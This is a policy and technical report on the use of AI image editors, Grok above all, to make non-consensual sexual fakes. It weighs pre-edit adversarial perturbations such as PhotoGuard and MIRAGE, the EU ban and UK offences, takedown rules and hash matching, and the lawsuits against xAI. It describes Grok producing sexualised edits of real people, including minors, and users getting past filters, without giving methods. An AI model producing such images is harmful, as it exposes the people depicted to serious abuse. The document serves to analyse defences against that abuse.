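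Someone who doesn't know which editor made a suspicious photograph currently has to try one company's checker after another. OpenAI's public tool finds marks only in files that OpenAI's own products have processed, and Google's Gemini missed the fake unmasked face for a similar reason. The European Commission allows providers to rely on their own detectors for now, but expects a common standard that would let one program read every provider's marks.

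## The case for protecting photographs before they are edited

Refusals and marks both depend on whoever makes or runs the image editor. The musician Julie Yukari had no say in the filters on Grok, which strangers used to alter her New Year's Eve photograph. People who favour advance protection think nobody should have to rely on the maker of a tool they never chose. They want the owner of a photograph to be able to add a protective perturbation before posting it, so that later AI edits fail.

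In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) argue for protecting photographs before they are edited, mainly against open-weight editors, which people can run without filters or marks. They also point out that a model's maker can try to remove a whole subject from the model, but consent concerns individual photographs, and an instruction that is harmless for one photograph may be harmful for another.

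One difficulty is that the person in a photograph is often not the person who posts it. A pupil can't add a perturbation to the class picture on her school's website, or to a photo a friend took at a party.

### How PhotoGuard works

Researchers had already tried to disrupt older face-manipulation software in this way when Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, applied the idea to diffusion models. Their method, PhotoGuard, set the pattern for later work. Its simpler version exploits the fact that the editor first compresses a photograph into an internal encoding. The software looks for a small change that makes this encoding resemble that of another picture, such as a plain grey one:

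$$\delta_{\text{enc}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the change, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ the encoding of the grey picture. The formula selects the change that brings the photograph's encoding closest to the grey picture's. The condition under "min" limits the change in any single colour value to $\epsilon$. The software works out whether to raise or lower each value, changes it slightly, trims any change over the limit and repeats this 200 times. The altered photograph looks much the same to a person, but the editor receives an encoding close to that of a grey rectangle.

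Researchers usually write the limit as a fraction of 255, because a pixel stores red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, each number can rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. PhotoGuard allowed twice as much, 16/255.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has $n=786{,}432$ colour values. Suppose the encoding responds equally strongly to each. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the software instead sets every change to shift the encoding in the same direction, the effect grows with $n$, which makes it $\sqrt{n}\approx 887$ times as large. Real networks don't respond equally to every value, but Salman and colleagues did find that random noise of the same strength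 barely disturbed the edits.

The encoder version has a weakness, which is that the editor can still follow the text. Asked to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding, it still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. The stronger version therefore works through the whole editing process, $f$, and pushes the finished picture towards a chosen target:

$$\delta_{\text{diff}}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

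To find this change, the software has to trace each pixel's effect back through many rounds of noise removal. Tracing all of them needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had, so they traced only a few, which was still enough to make the wedding suits disappear.

Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results from protected and unprotected copies. On a common similarity score, where 1 means identical, the pairs averaged 0.75 with random noise, 0.58 with the encoder version and 0.50 with the stronger version. For each picture, they searched for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected copy, then reused it for the protected one. This isolates the effect of the protection, but it doesn't show how often a forger who kept trying would succeed.

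### A different picture can still be harmful

A low similarity score shows that protection changed the edit, but the edit may still be harmful. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) uses a stricter test. Under this test, protection is not fully effective if the edited picture looks real and closely follows the request.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of such protections against edits that undress people. The test used 648 AI-made pictures of clothed adults, so that no real person was exposed, and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less nudity. Unprotected pictures scored 0.49, because the edit often failed even without protection. Pictures protected with PhotoGuard scored 0.33, which means they ended up showing more nudity than the unprotected ones. PhotoGuard did make the faces much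 harder to recognise, but an abuser can still name the victim when posting the picture.

Only one of the four protections tested, AdvPaint, worked well, scoring 0.95. The editor in this test regenerates a selected part of the picture, and AdvPaint succeeded only when the protector had guessed that part exactly. A small mismatch lowered its score to 0.74 and a larger one to 0.28. Success in this test was almost unrelated to the similarity score that Salman and colleagues had used (correlation −0.18), so good results on that score are weak evidence that a protection would have helped Yukari.

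### Tests on instruction-based editors

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model. Three studies from 2026 present protections designed for the newer multimodal editors: the study by Grebe and colleagues, *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues) and *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues).

The first two groups target attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the new picture draws on each part of the input. In *Copying As Defense*, the shares for the instruction ($a$), the unfinished picture ($b$) and the source photograph ($r$) always add up to one:

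$$a+b+r=1$$

An earlier method, DeContext, tried to lower the editor's attention to the photograph, $r$, so that the editor would ignore it. But this leaves more attention for the instruction, which the editor can still carry out. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead raised $r$, which made the editor copy the photograph rather than change it. With everything else the same, lowering $r$ reduced successful edits only from 81.6% to 80.7%, whereas raising it reduced them to 5.1%. Grebe and colleagues also raise $r$, but spread the attention thinly across the photograph so that the editor can't pick out details.

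Zhao and colleagues instead disturb the vision-language model that interprets the photograph and the request. They scored edits from 0 to 10 for how well they followed the instruction, while the other two groups counted successful edits. All three groups used AI judges, and Grebe and colleagues also had people rate the results. Those human ratings fell from 89% to 4% on FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs' open-weight editor.

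| Study | Editor | Unprotected | Older encoder-based protection | New protection | Limit for new protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX.2 | 81% | 12% | 3% | 4/255 |
| Grebe and colleagues | FIBO-Edit | 58% | 32% | 10% | 12/255 |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, full-body pictures | FLUX.1 Kontext | 82% | 82% | 5% | 12/255 |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, full-body pictures | FIBO-Edit | 82% | 81% | 56% | 12/255 |
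| Zhao and colleagues | Step1X-Edit | 8.9 out of 10 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 16/255 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen-Image-Edit | 9.3 out of 10 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 16/255 |

The older protection in the first four rows is PhotoGuard, and in the last two it is a similar method, EditShield. PhotoGuard was useful against FLUX.2, but it needed larger changes to the photograph than the new method did. Against FLUX.1 Kontext, it gave no protection. Because results vary this much between editors, it is hard to promise an owner anything without knowing which editor the abuser will use.

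Zhao and colleagues came closest to removing that problem, because they used one protected copy of each photograph on both editors and never optimised it against either. However, they built the protection on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that both editors contain, so it might not work against an editor that uses a different model.

These results also provide little evidence about edits that undress people. The harmful edits in Grebe and colleagues' benchmark concern defamation and graphic violence, while Abdel Magid and colleagues tested changes of clothing and setting.

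### Closed commercial editors

Protection that starts from a model's files is hard to build for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, because their makers don't release those files. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues tested five older methods in *MIRAGE* (2026), using 148 photographs with GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. No method stopped more than 14.2% of edits on any of the three. The method that reached 14.2% came from *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025), and its developers had designed it to work on unfamiliar models.

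MIRAGE alters an ordinary photograph so that the provider's filter classifies it as prohibited material, and the service refuses to edit it whatever the user asks. With changes to pixel values limited to 16/255, a level at which they can be visible, it blocked 100% of edits on GPT-Image-2, 88.5% on Gemini and 94% on Grok. At 8/255, in a smaller test with 48 pictures of people, it blocked 90%, 75% and 77% respectively, and at 4/255 it blocked no more than half on any service.

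Nasery and colleagues argue that the method should last because providers would rather refuse a harmless edit than risk a harmful one. But it works by causing over-refusal, and providers have a commercial reason to correct that. The owner also can no longer make harmless edits, and a friend who innocently uploads the protected picture might be flagged for a policy violation. The final tests were on June 10, 2026, and the results for Grok had changed markedly within that month. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released newer editors since, so the current success rate is unknown.

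### Compression, new models and old photographs

Social networks routinely compress and resize uploads, which can damage a perturbation before any abuser sees the picture. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, fairly strong compression raised the score for protected pictures on Qwen-Image-Edit from 2.0 to 6.5, compared with 9.4 for unprotected pictures. On Step1X-Edit, the score rose only from 1.3 to 2.1. Developers can prepare for this by optimising the perturbation on compressed and cropped copies. When Grebe and colleagues did so, edits of their protected pictures succeeded at 3% of the unprotected rate, but this rose to 55% after compression and resizing meant to imitate a social network. At its stronger setting, MIRAGE was more robust. Compression, resizing and simulated screenshots had no measurable effect on it, though cropping in the style of a social media preview reduced refusals to between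 73% and 77%.

New models are a harder problem, because the owner has to choose a perturbation before those models exist. Some protection carries over between closely related models. Perturbations that Grebe and colleagues made for one version of FLUX.2 kept edit success at 6% or less on four others, including a smaller model. For unrelated future models, Salman and colleagues proposed that developers offer a protection service and train each new model to keep responding to old perturbations. This might work, but owners would again depend on the maker of the tool, which removes much of the appeal of protecting photographs themselves. Someone could also use a model whose maker had not taken part.

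The main critical study is about similar tools that artists use to stop models from learning their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Crowd workers compared imitations based on protected art with imitations based on unprotected art. If protection made no difference, they would prefer the imitations based on protected art half the time. When the researchers used the most effective method to get around the protections, workers preferred those imitations more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the work. For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers made no attempt to defeat it. They concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

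Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific techniques in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that this doesn't protect art already published with an earlier version, and that the next forger can adapt again. Whoever protects a picture has to do it before forgers choose their methods, and can't change the copies that others have downloaded. The study's percentages come from training a model on 18 works by each artist, so they don't apply to editing a single photograph, although anyone protecting a photograph has the same disadvantage. In Nasery and colleagues' most damaging test, an opponent using their own AI tools cut MIRAGE's refusals to about 10% or less.

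Salman and colleagues wanted to make abuse harder and did not claim to make it impossible, which is reasonable if many abusers are casual. Some users in the Grok surge would probably have given up if their first attempt had failed. But weak protection can leave someone worse off if she trusts it and posts a picture she would otherwise have kept private.

Someone whose photograph is already online can replace the original post with a protected version, but not the copies in archives or on strangers' computers. Protecting a large collection also takes time. Zhao and colleagues needed almost ten minutes per picture on a powerful workstation graphics card, so an album of 200 would take about 32 hours. A platform could protect photographs for its users, ideally after compressing them.

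### Settings and opt-outs

A setting can protect a photograph without altering it, if the company running the editor respects the setting. Social Media Today reported that in March 2026 X added a switch to its upload menu that stops Grok from making altered versions of a user's pictures and videos. According to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, neither X nor xAI announced the switch, and users found it in the iPhone app.

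The switch helps only people who know about it, and it covers only what they upload themselves. It presumably doesn't protect a copy that a stranger saves and posts, and it doesn't affect other companies' editors. It is unclear how reliably Grok applies the setting. Fontana and colleagues were still finding intimate edits of real people in Grok's public replies that month, but their totals don't show whether anyone pictured had turned it on.

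A likeness opt-out applies to a person rather than a file, so it could also cover old photographs and pictures taken by others. OpenAI offers one to adult public figures, but extending it to everyone would be awkward because a pupil who feared a fake nude would have to give reference pictures of herself to one AI company after another, including companies whose tools she has never used, so that their systems could recognise her.

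## The case for banning undressing tools and holding their makers responsible

Operators of undressing apps have no reason to honour an opt-out, so a pupil can't protect herself from fake nudes by opting out. Supporters of a ban would make the tool's maker responsible for preventing them. A maker can prevent thousands of fakes by changing or withdrawing one product, whereas victims have to track down each fake separately.

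Legislators in Brussels made this argument when the EU's ban on undressing tools took effect on December 2, 2026. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said victims had for too long needed to seek a remedy after discovering a picture. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing such pictures afterwards, or being open about their origin, "is not nearly enough" (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

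Supporters of a ban cite Grok as their main evidence that voluntary safeguards fail. Outsiders warned xAI about its image generator in August 2025, and when sexualised images later surged, X first responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them because it prioritised speed, edginess and market value.

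That is one company's record, and OpenAI and Google were filtering sexual edits before any law required it. But the episode does show that voluntary safeguards depend on the provider wanting them. The makers of undressing apps never wanted them, because undressing people is their business. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that customers can sign up with just an email address, get the first few pictures free, and need only an ordinary portrait of somebody else.

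### What the EU now prohibits

The European Parliament and Council added two prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including wholly or partly synthetic material.

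Consent has to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it has to be for that particular picture. Mikomi, the costume performer whose existing erotic pictures Grok users took as permission, had given no such consent. The ban therefore also covers tools that make an already revealing photograph more explicit.

An unconditional ban would have outlawed almost every capable image editor, since most could probably produce a nude if nothing stopped them. Lawmakers therefore prohibited providers from putting a system on the market in only two situations. The first is when the system's purpose is to make such pictures. The second is when the system's design or abilities make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. All three conditions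 in the second situation must be met, so a result that nobody can repeat, or one that takes an expert weeks of retraining, is presumably not enough.

The regulation's introductory text gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abusive accounts and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures from being made or make them sufficiently unlikely. The standard therefore depends on what the best companies can do, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate in 2028.

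The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the pictures, but the introductory text accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider whose filter stops 99 sexual edits in 100 could meet the second standard and still fail the first. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

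Deployers have a narrower duty and break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that retouches swimwear photographs with a badly filtered editor does not break it, even if one picture accidentally comes out nude. A boy who uses an editor at home to make a fake nude of a classmate has that purpose, but as a private user he isn't a deployer, so mainly criminal law applies to him.

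Lawmakers also made an exception for edits that don't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as changing the background of an existing nude or raising its contrast. The exception doesn't extend to child sexual abuse material, where even a brighter copy may do harm. A separate defence lets police generate or alter that material for an investigation and lets testers check whether a system complies. The ban doesn't cover medical simulations and clothes try-on apps as long as they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented.

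### The bikini problem

The regulation lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people that show none of these parts and nothing sexually explicit.

Much of what the @Grok account posted in January 2026 showed women in bikinis or underwear. Julie Yukari's ordeal began with requests to strip her to a bikini. The ban that the Grok scandal did much to bring about would apparently allow a tool that made only such pictures of adults, unless the fabric was transparent or the pose sexually explicit. It would cover the far more explicit pictures that AI Forensics found in private conversations with Grok. X's own rule of January 14 is stricter on this point, because it forbids editing real people into revealing clothing.

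Lawmakers drew the line there because they had to justify the ban as a limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business, so they describe it as closely tailored. A ban that reached swimwear would also affect fashion retailers and holiday advertisements. But a picture can be humiliating without showing a nipple. Canadian MPs faced the same problem in April 2026, when they amended a criminal justice bill to cover "nearly nude" fakes but voted down a proposal to add humiliating scenes, such as a woman covered in blood or bruises.

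### Three tools under the test

The case for a ban is easiest to make against dedicated undressing apps, because making these pictures is their purpose and no filter can make them compliant. The regulation requires the provider of a system intended for intimate pictures to distribute it in a way that reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown. Terms of use that require customers to have consent don't meet this standard, because a box ticked by the uploader is not evidence that the person shown agreed. An app that verified the identity and agreement of everyone pictured could remain legal, though it would lose most of the customers who make this trade profitable.

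A general editor with filters, such as ChatGPT's, isn't meant for undressing people, but its provider can foresee that some users will try. OpenAI, for example, tests its own models with sexual prompts. Whether such an editor is legal therefore depends on its safeguards. Koever notes that users can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google. A single workaround doesn't make the editor illegal, because the standard for safeguards is "reasonable and adequate", not perfect. But the provider has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including ways around its filters. A company that knew of a workaround and left it open for months would be in a much weaker position than one that hadn't known about it.

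According to Koever, if a general chatbot fails the test, the ban applies to the part that generates the pictures. X could in principle comply by switching off that part of Grok and keeping the rest running.

Open-weight editors are the hardest case. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman when plainly asked, and only 3% (evidently of a larger group) had any moderation. A tool like that seems to fail every part of the test, because the result is foreseeable and repeatable, the tool needs no modification, and it has no safeguards.

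A maker who publishes only model files might argue that the ban doesn't apply, because it covers AI "systems" and the regulation elsewhere distinguishes a system from the model it is built on. That argument looks doubtful, because the lawmakers mention open-source releases when they discuss what a provider should do about circumvention. They accept that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, which helps a maker who can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It helps less if the maker released the model with no protection, since cleaning the data and training the model to refuse are both possible before release.

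If the maker did build in protection, Koever reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model to remove it becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The original maker should then be safe if the removal took "significant technical modification". Further training on nude pictures probably qualifies, but deleting one line that calls a filter, the kind of protection some downloadable editors come with, probably doesn't. The draft guidelines will matter most here, because a strict reading would push makers to put safeguards into the model itself.

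AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that investigates automated systems, warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others would cripple free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The final text addresses much of that concern, because a developer's responsibility depends on what was foreseeable and what was reasonable. But a small research group still has to test its model for this use before publishing it.

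### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky points out. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for any small company the percentage sets the limit:

$$0.07\times €2\text{ million}=€140{,}000$$

An undressing site with sales of €2 million a year faces a fine of at most €140,000, which a profitable operator might treat as a business expense. An order to withdraw the product from the market would hurt such a company more, if the authorities can find the company.

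National authorities do most of the enforcement. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable in the EU on December 3. The ban was only a day old, too soon to judge it, but the sites' operators had known the start date since July.

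The European Commission is also trying to make the apps harder to find. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop undressing apps from spreading through their services. Working through these companies may be more effective than pursuing each operator, because an app with hidden owners still needs customers to find it. People can also complain to the authorities or go straight to court.

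The European Commission itself supervises AI systems inside very large platforms, such as Grok on X. Two provisions could slow it down. Its assessment starts with the platform's own risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that X's reports never assessed Grok. The Commission also can't reuse information from a case under one law in a case under the other unless the company agrees.

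### Britain's criminal offences

In January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal, the British government announced plans to ban undressing tools. By October 15, police had guidance on the new offences in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The offences, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, concern tools that create or share fake intimate images. The images are "purported" because they only appear to show the person's body.

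The guidance is addressed to chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and nuclear police, and may also help charities that support victims. It is non-statutory, so it explains the offences but can't widen them.

If the EU fines a company, its developer can close it and start another, but a criminal conviction follows the developer personally. The offences cover supplying tools as well as making them, so in principle someone who only distributes another person's tool is at risk too. But a conviction requires a higher standard of proof than a regulator's fine, and British police can't easily arrest an operator who lives abroad and hides behind a shell company. For those operators, the EU's pressure on app stores and search engines looks more promising than either penalty.

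### Removal within 48 hours

Banning a tool does not remove the pictures it has already made. In the United States, victims can ask platforms to remove them under the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. Platforms that carry users' posts must let people report intimate pictures published without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the picture down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, enforces these requirements.

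The person in the picture, or someone acting for her, has to identify the picture, explain how to find it and state in good faith that she didn't consent. She doesn't have to prove that it is fake, so she needn't argue about whose body it shows. But the Act, like the EU's ban, covers exposed intimate parts and sexual conduct, so it gives little help to a woman whose photograph has been altered to show her in a bikini.

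According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the UK now also has a 48-hour rule, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

A 48-hour deadline for handling complaints would have been a great improvement for Maddie, the student whose reports to X went unanswered, but it is still slow compared with the tools. At the rate the New York Times estimated for January, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised pictures of women in that time.

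Shultz and colleagues think removal is the wrong place to concentrate effort. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or candid shots of women in public life. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

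That headline figure is a better measure of exposure to this trade than of how many fakes there are. The researchers found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women, or about one in 35 of the women members. Many of the others appeared only in search results whose pictures were gone or may never have existed, since some sites use politicians' names just to attract visitors.

One of their findings does support banning the tools over requiring the removal of pictures. The researchers found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which place a link to an undressing app beside the politician's biography or official portrait. Such a page may contain no fake picture to remove, even though it directs every visitor to a tool for making one.

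Shultz and colleagues also object that EU law relies on victims to find and report the pictures, and that its strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. They propose duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, and want search engines to drop every result from a domain that authorities have seized. These businesses are fewer than the sites and easier to identify, though a payment company may not know what a customer with a harmless-sounding name is selling.

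### How hash matching finds copies

After a platform removes a picture, someone else can upload it again. Hash matching, which providers also use against known abuse images, can recognise the copy without a person looking at it. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey cells, nine across and eight down. For each pair of adjacent cells in a row, it records whether the left cell is brighter than the right. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit fingerprint.

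Saving the picture again at lower quality changes the exact pixel values but hardly affects which of two large cells is brighter, so perhaps two or three bits change. The software therefore counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints and reports a match if the number is no higher than a limit, $t$. If the bits of two unrelated pictures agree or differ like coin tosses, the chance of a false match is

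$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{64}{k}\frac{1}{2^{64}}$$

With $t=10$, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is about one in 100 million. But a platform compares every upload with its whole list, so with a million fingerprints on the list, about 1% of innocent uploads would match something, or a million in every 100 million. Lowering the limit to $t=5$ reduces that to about 45. These figures treat fingerprints as random coin tosses. Real pictures resemble one another more than that, because so many have a bright sky above dark ground, and working systems use longer fingerprints to compensate.

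The lower limit means that more altered copies are missed. Cropping or mirroring a picture shifts every cell, so the copy can easily differ in more than five bits. Software can also compare some mirrored or cropped versions, but it can't cover every change. The American duty is only to look for "identical" copies, which this method does well.

AI editors make this weakness in fingerprint matching worse. An abuser whose fake is removed can make another from the same photograph in seconds, with a different pose or background, and the new fake's fingerprint won't be on any list. Looser matching might catch some of these fakes, but it might also lead the platform to delete the victim's own harmless original, because a fake that keeps the face, the room and the light can have nearly the same fingerprint as the photograph it came from.

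Adults can use the method without handing the picture to anybody. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, creates the fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, and someone who has only heard about a fake may not have one.

### Where the cases against X and xAI stand

The EU's ban can't apply to the images Grok produced in January because it took effect eleven months later. Regulators have had to rely on platform, privacy and criminal law instead.

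| Authority | Law | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation in January 2026; no decision by December 3 |
| Ofcom | UK online safety law | Opened an investigation on January 12; still reporting on it in October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Canadian privacy law | Found in June that Grok's image generation broke the law |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Opened an investigation in February |
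| UK Information Commissioner | UK data protection law | Opened investigations of X and xAI on February 3 |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's offices on February 3; Elon Musk missed a hearing on April 20 |
| California attorney general | State law | Announced an investigation on January 14 |

Vergnolle regards the European Commission's case as a test of the Digital Services Act as a whole, because nobody disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. From the legal and technical links between the two services, Vergnolle concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a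 "low risk item", and X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access.

If the Commission accepts that a platform may choose which of its services to assess, the duty loses much of its value. Vergnolle also doubts whether new provisions such as the ban are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. This is a good objection in the case of X, but it has less force against undressing apps, which are far too small for the Digital Services Act's strongest duties to apply. The EU also had no comparable rule for these apps until December.

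Ofcom's case is taking a similar amount of time. In mid-October, Ofcom (2026) was still reporting on the Grok investigation, in an update that also covered X's handling of posts about hate and terrorism.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner has made the clearest finding so far, perhaps because the case fell under privacy law. The commissioner didn't need to decide whether a bikini exposes an intimate part, because privacy law governs how a company may use somebody's personal information, including her photograph, whether the result shows her in swimwear or nude. The Irish investigation also relies on privacy law. Among other things, it is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing people's pictures, built data protection into the design and assessed the risks beforehand. The weakness of this approach is its penalties, at least in Canada, where the commissioner can recommend changes and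 take a company to court but can't impose a fine under the federal law.

Some governments acted much faster by blocking Grok altogether. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the week. All three had restored access by February 1, Malaysia after X announced further safeguards and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The effect of the blocks is hard to judge, because X announced its worldwide restriction on January 14 under pressure from many countries at once. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok harmlessly. But losing a whole market gives a company a reason to respond within days, which a fine several years away doesn't.

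In the United States, both states and victims have acted. California has opened an investigation, and Minnesota has a law against undressing tools, which meets a free-speech objection. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15, saying Grok users had made sexualised fakes from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March after a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images. They asked for damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such material. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information.

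These suits apply the idea that a maker should be held responsible for what its tool foreseeably does. Vergnolle cites an amended complaint against xAI that alleges a failure to use "industry-standard guardrails". This standard is close to the EU's test, which also compares a provider with the state of the art. The filters at OpenAI and Google may therefore serve as evidence against a company that lacks them. Plaintiffs have also accused xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material. Both claims remain allegations, and a court would need to see xAI's training data to settle the claim about training.

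A lawsuit can compensate a victim, which neither the EU's fines nor a British conviction would do directly. But suing takes money, time and a willingness to have the pictures discussed in court, so most of the women Grok undressed will never sue. The sums at stake may still be large enough to influence the company. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing. In the same week in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website.

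## The case for punishing the abuser and leaving general tools open

The lawsuits against xAI would hold a company responsible for pictures that its users asked for. Some people think the law should instead punish whoever makes or spreads a harmful fake and leave general editing software alone, because they see the wrong as something one person does to another.

The Singapore crocodile case fits this view well. The edit was ordinary, and the landscaper's offence was passing the picture off as real.

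Many edits that look suspicious are lawful. A cartoonist may want a president in a boxing ring, a newsroom may fake a photograph to show readers how easy it is, and an adult performer may edit nude pictures of herself. Whether such an edit wrongs anybody depends on consent, purpose and what the user does next, all of which a court can investigate by questioning witnesses. Punishing abusers also does not restrict harmless users. But punishment comes after the abuser has hurt somebody, so it prevents abuse only if potential abusers expect the police to catch them.

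### Who holds this view

X took this position during the Grok surge in January 2026, when it said that users who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The comparison is convenient for X because it leaves out the company's role in making a new picture with its own software, rather than hosting one the user already had. xAI has since begun suing users it accuses of getting around Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

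Civil-liberties critics have a different concern, which is badly drafted laws. In *Nudification stories*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody accept that governments have a legitimate interest in stopping people from digitally undressing others without consent. They object to badly drafted laws partly because a court may strike one down and leave the public thinking that judges have approved the apps. Someone who shares this objection could still support vigorous prosecution, and even a narrower law on tools.

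Defenders of open-weight models, such as AlgorithmWatch, object to holding makers liable for every misuse of their models by others. Liability could instead begin with the person who turns a model into an undressing service. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) took this approach in a lawsuit against the operators of undressing sites, alleging that the sites exploited open-source models. The sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

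According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing a class action in California, the amended complaint also names Stability AI, alleging that the company trained open-weight models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. If a court finds this true, the usual defence of open models would help Stability AI much less, because the company itself would have done wrong before any user downloaded a model.

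### What Minnesota prohibited

The main legal test of this view is in Minnesota, whose legislature passed a ban on undressing tools in spring 2026 by 197 votes to 1. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it. An edit counts only if it shows an intimate part that the original didn't, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable person in the picture.

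The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law also forbids advertising such tools.

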